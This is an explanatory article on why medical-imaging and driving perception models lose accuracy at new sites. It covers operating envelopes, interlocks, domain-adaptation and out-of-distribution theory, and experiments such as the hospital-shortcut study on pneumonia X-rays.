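# Why AI perception systems lose accuracy at new sites, and whether their operating limits can be enforced

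## Sites, operating envelopes and interlocks

A perception system is an AI system that turns images or other sensor data into a finding, such as "suspected cancer" on a hospital scan or "vehicle ahead" on a car's camera. Developers build and test each system on data from a limited number of sites. A site is a place of use with its own equipment, people and conditions, such as a hospital, a city or a farm. Accuracy often falls when the system is used at a new site, and this loss is called the site-to-site drop. Developers usually state the conditions under which their system works, which together form its operating envelope. Stating the envelope in a manual does not ensure that anything keeps the system inside it.

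A breast-screening programme that uses a commercial AI system to score mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer may extend it to a second hospital with machines from a different maker. Even if nobody retrains the model or changes a setting, and the software runs without an error message, the same score can mean something different there. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* that the same cut-off in a Swiss programme caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines and 65.7% on Philips machines, though the Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers.

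### From patient to decision

The difference can arise at any stage, from the woman's own anatomy to the decision to call her back for more tests. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (Goldring, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in detail, starting with the breast itself. Glandular tissue and some tumours absorb X-rays to nearly the same degree, so a dense breast can hide a cancer. Density changes with age and with hormone replacement therapy, so a hospital with younger patients gives the model different images even if its machines are identical to those elsewhere.

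Next, a radiographer compresses the breast, usually to between 20 and 100 millimetres. A thicker breast needs a longer exposure, which increases movement blur, and more energetic X-rays, which weaken contrast. The anode and filter in the X-ray tube shape the beam, while the detector and the grid that catches scattered rays affect sharpness and noise. A higher dose gives a cleaner image but exposes the woman to more radiation. Some makers let the hospital choose the balance between the two, so two machines of the same model can produce images of different quality.

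The machine then corrects the raw image for faulty detector elements and uneven response. This corrected "for processing" image contains far more shades than the human eye can distinguish. The maker's software therefore compresses the range, adjusts the contrast and may sharpen edges or suppress noise to produce the "for presentation" image that radiologists read. This software is proprietary, and some suppliers adjust it to suit a hospital's preferences. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that AI companies nonetheless build their products on the processed images, largely because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed ones.

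The same audit gives an idea of how much the settings vary within one country. Mackenzie and colleagues gathered data on 498 mammography systems across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. They counted seven models, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. On Siemens machines the dose ranged from 80% to 150% of the maker's standard, and only about a third of the machines sat at the standard itself. One screening unit had processing settings that carried its own name and matched no other Siemens machine in the audit. Sites also change over time: among 26 Hologic machines that one physics department tested between 2011 and 2024, two to six software versions were in use at any one moment. (The audit covers settings and not AI accuracy. It shows how many openings for a drop exist, and leaves unknown how many of them lead to one.)

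The model computes a score from the finished image; in the Swiss programme, the score ran from 0 to 100. Training determines which features affect the score. A model may have learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer at the development sites but has no lasting link to it, such as a marker that one hospital prints on its images. Any difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift, and every stage before the model can cause it.

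Finally, the software flags the image if its score reaches a threshold. What people do next also differs between sites. In the Swiss programme, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a consensus conference discusses the case if either sees something suspicious. A flag may have quite a different effect when a radiologist working alone sees it at the end of a long list.

A driving system works in much the same way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the process into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Sensors capture the road, perception models turn the data into objects such as pedestrians and signs, planning software picks a course, and low-level controllers steer or brake. The site can affect this process through nightfall, heavier fog than the designers expected, a camera that has started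 to blur, or road signs of an unfamiliar design. The main difference from mammography is that nobody does the radiologist's job of checking the findings before the system acts on them.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the two hospitals use the same threshold, and each screens 50 women with cancer and 10,000 without. The figures below are invented to keep the numbers round.

| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
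|---|---|---|
| First hospital: flagged | 45 | 2,000 |
| First hospital: not flagged | 5 | 8,000 |
| Second hospital: flagged | 33 | 500 |
| Second hospital: not flagged | 17 | 9,500 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. It is 90% at the first hospital (45 of 50) and 66% at the second (33 of 50). Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves unflagged. It is 80% at the first hospital and 95% at the second. Radiologists at the second hospital therefore get far fewer false alarms, and someone who watched only their workload might conclude that the system had improved.

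Raising the threshold increases specificity but reduces sensitivity, and lowering it does the reverse. One common method, used by Blum and colleagues, is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the table the index is 0.70 at the first hospital and 0.61 at the second. The formula contains a value judgement. Each extra cancer found adds 1/50 to the index and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/10,000, so with these numbers maximising the index means treating a missed cancer as exactly as bad as 200 false alarms. A programme may well want to weight them differently.

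The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. Each hospital in the table has 50 × 10,000 = 500,000 possible pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, and its AUC is the share of those pairs in which the woman with cancer scores higher, with ties counting half.

The AUC therefore helps distinguish two problems. If the new machine's images lower every score by ten points, the order of the women and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold now misses cancers. Recalibration (resetting the threshold or the scores for a site) fixes this. If instead the scores of sick and healthy women overlap more than before, the AUC falls, and no new threshold can correct the order.

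An external validation tests a system on data from a site that supplied no development data. It shows whether the system can work at any new site. Finding out whether it works at the hospital that is about to buy it takes a site validation, which is a test on that hospital's own data.

### The operating envelope

The automated driving industry calls the operating envelope the operational design domain, or ODD. The reference definition is in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. The British Standards Institution's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the wording of J3016's 2018 edition, which defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". Those conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, or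 the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic and road.

Standardland's *ODD*, a glossary entry, adds the example of a driverless vehicle that may operate only within a set area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. It also describes a motorway feature limited to slow traffic, fair weather and well-kept roads with good lane markings. Only level 5, the top of SAE's scale of driving automation, is defined as having no such limits.

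Medicine has no ODD. The nearest equivalent is the intended use, the maker's statement of what a device is for, which typically covers the patients it suits and the people who may act on its output. The mammography software in the Swiss study, for instance, was meant for use alongside human readers. Both an intended use and an ODD define where the maker's claims apply, but an intended use tends to focus on purpose and user while an ODD focuses on surroundings, and the two carry different legal duties. Hodge and colleagues write that nobody can assume an autonomous system's safety guarantees hold outside its ODD. The idea has also spread beyond cars. According to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies its version of the term to any AI-based system.

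An operating envelope can be too wide. Blum and colleagues report that the system they tested was licensed for all mammography devices. The Philips machines on which it did poorly were therefore inside the envelope, and even perfect enforcement would not have blocked their use. Goldring and colleagues presumably have this sort of gap in mind when they ask developers to define the subgroups for which a model is valid whenever the data can't cover every subgroup.

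An envelope can also be incomplete. Christensen and colleagues define it as the set of points that satisfy every one of a list of yes-or-no rules, where each coordinate of a point is a condition such as speed or altitude. Some rules are simple ranges. Others tie conditions together, as when a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed, or an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. Experts normally write the rules early in development, and they tend to leave gaps in the joint ones because hardly anyone can foresee how a condition like weather will interact with all the others. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the envelope from recorded data instead, so that a point counts as inside if it is close enough to points already accepted. That removes some guesswork, but the envelope will still have gaps wherever nobody collected data.

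The envelope also doesn't match what the model has learned, so a car can stay inside its envelope and still meet an input that its model handles badly. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the envelope, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may still miss the European sign if the training set held only a few pictures of it.

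### Four ways to treat a limit

After deciding on a limit, a maker can use it in several ways. Suppose the limit is that the mammography system works only with listed machine models.

The list can go in the instructions for use. This costs almost nothing, and it works if the person who connects the new machine has read the list and has authority to stop.

**The software can warn the user.** It compares the machine model with the list and shows a message when it finds no match. The radiologist sees the message at the right moment but can dismiss it, and people who see a warning many times a day learn to dismiss it.

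An **interlock** is software that blocks the system, withholds its output or forces a safe state when a condition is not met. The user cannot override it. With an interlock, the mammogram from the unlisted machine gets no score, and the radiologists read it as they did before the hospital bought the system.

Some conditions change while the system is running, so checking them once at the start isn't enough. Under guidance from the University of York, an autonomous vehicle must detect when the defined conditions no longer hold, then either hand control back to a human driver or reach a "minimum risk condition", such as a standstill in a safe place.

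Fallbacks and interlocks overlap, since a fallback that nobody can override is itself an interlock, but they differ in what happens when the system stops. Withholding a mammogram score is safe because radiologists still read the scan as usual. Switching off a car's perception at motorway speed would be dangerous, so the designers have to build a safe state for the car to enter as well as the check that triggers it. Handing over to a driver counts as a safe state only if the driver is ready, so the car has to check that too.

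A check that blocks violations can also block permitted use. It has a sensitivity (the share of real violations it catches) and a specificity (the share of permitted uses it allows). A hospital whose system refuses one good image in ten will soon look for a way around the check.

### Recorded, sensed and hidden conditions

A limit can become an interlock only if software can tell whether its condition holds. Existing schemes sort conditions for other purposes. The international specification for driving domains, as summarised in iTeh's *Road Vehicles*, distinguishes static from dynamic attributes, which helps engineers describe a road and its traffic. The classification below groups conditions by what software could check, which is more useful for the question of enforcement. It does not come from any standard.

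| Kind of condition | In medicine | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Scanner model; version of the image-processing software | Location; speed |
| Sensed | Movement blur; a skin fold from poor positioning | Fog; worn lane markings |
| Hidden | How common the disease is among local patients; how many local cancers are of a hard-to-see type | How often people cross away from crossings; how common an unusual type of vehicle is |

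A recorded condition is one that software can read directly. Medical images carry a header in a standard format called DICOM, with fields for the machine's model, its software version and often the processing settings. In a car, the speedometer and satellite positioning provide the speed and location. Ordinary software can then check the rule reliably by comparing the recorded value with the permitted one.

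However, the header record may be incomplete or wrong. Mackenzie and colleagues found missing fields and warn from experience that even completed ones can contain errors. Manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, often as an alphanumeric code with no key, and on some Hologic machines a single field held 145 separate entries. The choice of field also matters, because a rule based only on the model name will pass two machines of the same model with very different dose settings.

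Software must estimate a sensed condition from the image or other sensor data because there is no field to read. It usually does this with a runtime monitor, which checks while the system runs whether an input or situation lies inside the envelope. Some monitors look for one named problem, such as blur. Others use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which scores how unlike the development data an input is. Both kinds need someone to choose a threshold, and both will accept some inputs that lie outside the envelope and reject some that lie inside it. A monitor that is itself a trained model can also lose accuracy at a new site. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for roughly this reason, since a learned detector would need its own training, safety case and, eventually, ODD.

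Whether a condition is recorded or has to be sensed can change. A breast implant is recorded if the radiographer has filled in the header field; otherwise, software has to detect it in the image. A system can calculate when the sun sets from the time and its position, without using a camera to detect daylight. A maker who wants an enforceable limit can sometimes get one by adding a field or an instrument.

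Hidden conditions are harder to detect, because no single input contains them. At the first hospital in the table, 45 of the 2,045 flagged women had cancer, or about 2%. Suppose the system moved to a clinic that sees only women whom doctors have referred with symptoms, where 500 women have cancer for every 10,000 who do not. With sensitivity still at 90% and specificity at 80%, it would flag 450 women with cancer and 2,000 without, so about 18% of the flags would be right. A flag would be roughly eight times as likely to be right, but each mammogram might look just like one from the first hospital, so a monitor that inspects images one at a time could not detect the change.

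Detecting a hidden condition takes many local cases with known outcomes. A site can collect them before it relies on the system, for example by silent running, in which the system processes live inputs but the people making decisions don't see its output. Software can read the result of such a test, so a maker could in principle block its system from starting at a hospital that has no valid result on file. The interlock would then depend on the recorded result, although the underlying condition, which is what matters, would remain hidden.

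## What statistical theory says about accuracy at a new site

A hospital that installs a new system has thousands of its own images within months, but it may wait years to learn which patients had cancer. Judging the system's accuracy from the images alone would be much easier. Broadly, statistical learning theory shows that a site can do this only if it makes assumptions about how it differs from the development sites, and it can't confirm those assumptions from the images alone.

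### Three ways for sites to differ

Let x be an input, such as a mammogram, and let y be its label, meaning the true answer ("cancer" or "no cancer"). The joint distribution p(x, y) gives how often each combination of image and answer occurs at a site. It splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes the mix of images, and p(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a given image has cancer. The prevalence, p(y), is the share of patients who have cancer, and p(x|y) describes what images look like for patients with and without cancer.

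| Change | In imaging | In driving |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: p(x) changes and the chance of each label for a given input stays the same | A hospital screens more women with dense breasts | A city has more rain and more traffic at night |
| Prevalence shift: p(y) changes and each class looks the same as before | A clinic sees only women with symptoms, so more of them have cancer | A country road has more deer than a city street |
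| Changed labels: the same input earns a different label | Two laboratories draw the line between benign and malignant in different places | A yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States but marks a temporary lane through roadworks in Germany |

These definitions depend on what stays fixed, and they overlap. Prevalence shift also changes p(y|x), because a suspicious image is more likely to mean cancer where cancer is common. The last row of the table covers changes in p(y|x) that remain after allowing for prevalence. Real sites usually have several types of shift at once. A hospital with younger patients, for example, will see denser breasts and less cancer. A new scanner fits none of the definitions neatly, since it changes how the same breast looks.

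### A change in prevalence

If 10% of people at a site have a disease, then 1,000 people include 100 cases and 900 non-cases. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 of the cases and 90 of the non-cases, so 50% of its flags are correct.

At a site where only 1% of people have the disease, 1,000 people include 10 cases and 990 non-cases. The system flags 9 of the cases and 99 of the non-cases, so the share of flags that are correct falls to 9 in 108, or 8.3%. Radiologists there would see eleven false alarms for every correct flag, compared with one at the first site. A study that reported only sensitivity, specificity and AUC would show no drop.

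If the site somehow knows that only the prevalence has changed, it can work out the new prevalence without any labels. The system flags 10% of non-cases and 90% of cases, so the share of patients it flags equals 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence. If it flags 10.8% of patients, the prevalence is 1%.

### A change of scanner

Suppose the scores of non-cases follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of cases follow N(2,1). With a threshold of 1.28, the system flags 10% of non-cases and about 76% of cases. Its AUC is 0.92.

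The hospital then buys a scanner whose images add 0.5 to every score. The AUC is still 0.92, as after any uniform shift, but at the old threshold the system now flags about 22% of non-cases and 89% of cases. Among 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, it finds 12 or 13 more cancers at the cost of nearly 1,200 more false alarms. A scanner that subtracted 0.5 instead would cut the false alarms to about 4% of non-cases, but sensitivity would drop to 59%. (The section on monitoring gives threshold shifts that hospitals have measured.)

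Raising the threshold to 1.78 completely undoes the first change, but it is hard to know whether that is the right correction. At 1% prevalence, the share of women flagged rises from about 11% to 22%, and the hospital might raise the threshold until the share returns to 11%. That works if the scanner caused the rise, but if a larger share of the women now have cancer, the higher threshold will miss cases that the original one would have caught.

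### A bound on the error at a new site

The best-known theoretical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It puts a ceiling on a model's error at a new site, called the target (T), given its error at the development site, called the source (S). For any model h from a family of models H:

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

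The first term, error_S(h), is the model's error at the development site. The developer has labels there and can measure it.

The second term contains the divergence d(S, T), which measures how different the two sites' inputs are relative to the model family H. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the inputs at each site, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of models. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled images from both sites. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sites' images apart. If the classifier does little better than chance, that suggests the divergence is small for that kind of model. The full bound adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from unlabelled images, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

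The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in H can achieve across the two sites. If two laboratories label the same lesions differently, no model can match both sets of labels, and λ is large.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. At the new site, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their disagreement rate at the development site by at most half the divergence. At the development site, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three limits gives the bound.

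**A site cannot estimate λ without its own labels**, because λ includes the error of h* at the new site. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. A hospital with that data could measure the system's accuracy directly. Suppose the source error is 5% and half the divergence is 10%. The error at the new site is then at most 17% if λ is 2% and at most 55% if λ is 40%, but the unlabelled images look the same in both cases.

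According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), reducing the divergence between two sites' data may not be enough to make a model accurate at the new site if no model has a low error on both. This limits what developers can achieve by making images from different sites look more alike.

The bound is often too loose to use as a forecast. If a hospital prints its logo on every image and the model family can recognise it, a classifier can tell the sites apart perfectly. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound allows any error rate up to 100%, even if the logo does not reduce accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested their theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative across product types. For book and DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate expected from guessing. The distances were still useful for ranking product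 types, since models trained on more distant ones made more errors on clothing reviews.

The bound also concerns the overall error rate. In a screening programme where 50 of 10,050 women have cancer, a system that never flags anyone misses every cancer but has an error rate of 0.5%, which satisfies even a tight bound of 1%.

An extension of the theory covers developers who have some labelled data from the new site. The more the sites differ, the fewer local examples a developer needs before the old data stop being worth using. With values chosen to resemble the review experiment, that point came at about 3,130 labelled local examples. Beyond that number, the bound favours training on local data alone, however much old data the developer has.

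### Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee success

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method works in general unless both the divergence and λ are small, even under the covariate shift assumption that the same input always has the same chance of each label.

In their main example, each image is a point on a line, and the models are simple cut-offs. The development hospital produces only odd-numbered points, all healthy, while the new hospital produces only even-numbered points, all with cancer. The points alternate so finely that no stretch of the line holds noticeably more of one hospital's images, so the divergence is close to zero. No point occurs at both hospitals, so no point changes its label and the covariate shift assumption holds. Yet a model that is perfect at the development hospital is wrong about nearly every patient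 at the new one.

The general proof uses two possible cases, one in which all the new hospital's patients have cancer and one in which none do. Both are consistent with every labelled image from the development hospital and every unlabelled image from the new one. Whatever model the developer produces, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time. A similar construction shows that methods relying on covariate shift and a small λ can also fail when the divergence is large.

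The odd and even points are artificial, and similar real mammograms do tend to share a label, so the theorem doesn't show how often transfer fails in practice. It still matters because two real mammograms are almost never identical. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that when the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. A maker's assurance that "the same image means the same thing everywhere" therefore guarantees very little about accuracy at a new site.

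The obstacle disappears if the divergence and λ are both small, because ordinary training on the development data is then enough. Labels from the new site also remove it. Reweighting, a popular method that gives more weight to development images that resemble the new site's, doesn't reliably remove it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two cases with the same labelled development data and the same unlabelled data from the new site. Reweighting reduces the error at the new site from 100% to almost zero in one case, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

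Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which a large sample of unlabelled images from the new site reduces the number of labelled source examples a developer needs. But it also shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a finished system's accuracy at a new site, without labels from that site, is in general as hard as building a better system. Suppose a hospital knows the development site perfectly, including the labels, and also knows the exact mix of images at its own site. It can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if its assumptions about the shift leave a single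 possible p(y|x) at the new site, and that p(y|x) would already give it the best possible predictor.

They illustrate the problem with two overlapping bell curves. This invented example works the same way but needs only arithmetic. Every image looks either "suspicious" or "clear", and the system flags the suspicious ones. At the development site, 100 of the 1,000 women have cancer, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The system therefore flags 180 images, half of them from women with cancer. Of the 820 clear images, 10 are from women with cancer. At the new site, 340 of 1,000 images look suspicious, and nobody knows which women have cancer.

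| New site, 1,000 women | If only the mix of images changed (covariate shift) | If only the prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 178 | 300 |
| True flags | 170 | 270 |
| False flags | 170 | 70 |
| Missed cancers | 8 | 30 |
| Overall error | 17.8% | 10% |

Under covariate shift, half of the suspicious images still come from women with cancer, as at the development site. Under prevalence shift, the system still flags 90% of cases and 10% of non-cases, so a flag rate of 34% implies a prevalence of 30%. Both columns fit everything the hospital can see, and collecting more images wouldn't help it determine which kind of shift occurred.

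The obstacle disappears once the hospital knows which kind of shift has occurred. Under covariate shift, it can reweight the development cases by how common each kind of image is locally, provided that every local kind also occurred during development. Under prevalence shift, it can reweight them by how common each label is locally, which it infers from the local images. Using the method for one kind of shift when the other has occurred gives the wrong answer.

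Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical method, Average Thresholded Confidence, which uses the model's confidence score for each prediction. The developer uses labelled development data to set a threshold so that the share of predictions scoring below it equals the model's error rate on that data. The estimated error at the new site is the share of local predictions that score below the same threshold. In their tests on standard image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their own proof implies that the method must still fail for some shifts, and a hospital can't tell from its unlabelled images whether it is facing one of them. An estimate of low accuracy is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the hospital still needs a site validation if the estimate is high.

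### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A maker might have the system refuse inputs unlike its training data instead of trying to predict its accuracy. The theory of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection studies whether this can be learned from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data. They define unfamiliar data as inputs from classes absent in training, such as an animal that never appeared in a car's training images.

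One cause is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When some of them look the same, a detector has to accept both or refuse both. Which choice produces fewer errors depends on how many unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and familiar data contain no information about that. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) notes that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the developer knows the share of unfamiliar inputs in advance, but few developers will know it.

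Removing the overlap isn't enough either. However many familiar images a developer collects, gaps remain between them, and an unfamiliar kind of image could lie in any gap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) gives further impossibility results for the measures researchers commonly use to evaluate detectors.

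Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened the negative result. They showed that detection is still impossible in general without the limit on complexity, even if the developer can collect as much data as necessary, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work. They also found more conditions under which detection is possible.

Detection becomes possible if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and refuse the rest. Christensen and colleagues' proposed data-derived envelope rests on a similar idea. Detection is also possible without such a gap if the probability density of the familiar or the unfamiliar data changes smoothly enough. In both cases, the developer can know in advance how many examples are enough only if the familiar data also lie within a region of limited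 size. Otherwise the algorithm will eventually stop with a good detector, but nobody can predict when, which makes the work hard to plan or certify.

Fang and colleagues also found that a system can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. This is encouraging for a mammography system that receives a chest X-ray, or for a car whose camera is covered in snow. Detection is much less assured for a mammogram from a machine with slightly different processing, or for a road a little foggier than any in the training data, because such inputs probably overlap with familiar ones. These inputs are common when a system moves between sites. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Laboratory tests are needed to show how well actual detectors perform.

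Software can detect a change in its inputs more reliably by comparing a month of images with the development data than by judging each image separately, because a small difference adds up over many images. However, Garg and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, it cannot determine whether accuracy has changed too.

### Equal test scores, different models

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a positive result, a theorem by Ge and colleagues under which a model trained only on source data adapts to covariate shift without special treatment. The theorem requires that the model family contain the true relationship between image and label, and that the source data identify which member of the family it is. The excess error at the new site then falls in inverse proportion to the number of source examples, though more slowly if those examples carry little information about features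 that matter at the new site.

Modern image models often don't meet the requirement that the data determine a single answer. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the development site. Nothing in the process favors the model that would also work elsewhere, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

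The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long people stay infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same rate and therefore fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of peak infections differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test set, all scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The ordinary test scores were almost no help in predicting which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

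They ran a similar test on a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values of the final training stage, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk) on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The evidence is fairly modest because it comes from ten versions, one unfamiliar camera and 287 test images. The test also measured how much the versions differed, not how much accuracy fell on average.

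Underspecification differs from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the development data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks predicted cancer in the training data, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce the same fault. A fault caused by underspecification can appear in one version of a model and not in the next.

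A site validation therefore applies to the version that the site tested. A retrained version may behave differently on the hospital's scanner even if it gets the same score on the maker's test set. This variation can also help a site, because if a maker has ten versions that score equally well on its test set, a modest set of labelled local cases may show which works best there.

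## Experiments that isolate the causes of the drop

An experiment can show why a system loses accuracy at a new site if the researcher changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Unlabelled images can't show the cause. Such experiments are difficult across hospitals, which differ in patients, machines and record-keeping all at once. Researchers can come close by choosing patients so that only one statistic differs between hospitals, or by scanning the same piece of tissue on several scanners.

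### A shortcut in chest X-rays

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained an image network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, then measured its AUC on X-rays not used in training.

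| Training data | New patients from the same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The losses in accuracy between NIH and Mount Sinai were too large for chance to explain, and so was the joint model's loss in Indiana. The two single-hospital models did about as well in Indiana as at home, but the Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

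The joint model's AUC of 0.931 is misleading, because the same model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. As a result, roughly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute the AUC on the mixed test set match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A model that only recognises the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ranking patients by hospital alone, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

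A second network identified the correct hospital system for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal token that staff place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have prevented this, because when Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

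A hospital that trains a system only on its own patients can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the archive held the emergency images with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of machine predicted the disease. The researchers noticed the difference in machines only after looking through the images by hand.

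To test whether unequal prevalence caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. They kept overall prevalence at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
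| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The drop disappeared when pneumonia was equally common at the training sites. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the AUC was 0.26 higher at the training sites than in Indiana. Most of that gap came from the score at the training sites, which was 0.16 higher than with equal prevalence. The Indiana score was 0.09 lower, and the margins of error for the two Indiana scores overlap. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a shortcut inflates a developer's own results than that it makes the system worse elsewhere.

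A large drop doesn't always mean a model is bad, either. In the first table, the joint model's score dropped the most in Indiana but was still the highest there, although the margins of error overlap here too. A hospital that chose among the three models by the size of the drop would have rejected the one that scored highest outside its development sites.

The study's labels are another limitation. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Some of the drop in performance between those two hospitals may therefore come from labels that meant different things. The five artificial groups don't remove that problem, but they show that a difference in prevalence alone can cause such a drop.

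### The same tissue on several scanners

Pathologists look for cancer in thin slices of tissue on glass slides. The laboratory stains each slice, usually purple and pink with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and a scanner digitises the slide. Staining varies between laboratories, and images from different scanners vary in colour, sharpness and compression.

Camelyon17 is a widely used test of pathology models at unseen hospitals. It is one of the tasks that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected in *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks with real distribution shifts. The model has to decide whether the centre of a small image patch contains tumour tissue. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for adjusting the model, and a fifth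 supplies 85,054 for the final test.

Camelyon17 measures the combined effect of everything that changes at the fifth hospital, including the stain, the scanner and the patients. Some differences between hospitals are visible in the sample images in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), where one Camelyon hospital's tissue looks much more purple than another's.

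More recent work can also leave the cause of a drop unclear. *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology* (2026) describes a model that identifies how a laboratory preserved its tissue. It was right for 89% of slides from its home hospital in Munich, which used a Leica scanner, and for 81% of slides from a public archive that used a different Leica scanner. Accuracy was 56% on slides from a Philips scanner in Augsburg and 50% on slides from a 3DHISTECH scanner in Regensburg. The hospital changed along with the scanner, so differences in tissue handling may have contributed to what looks like a scanner effect.

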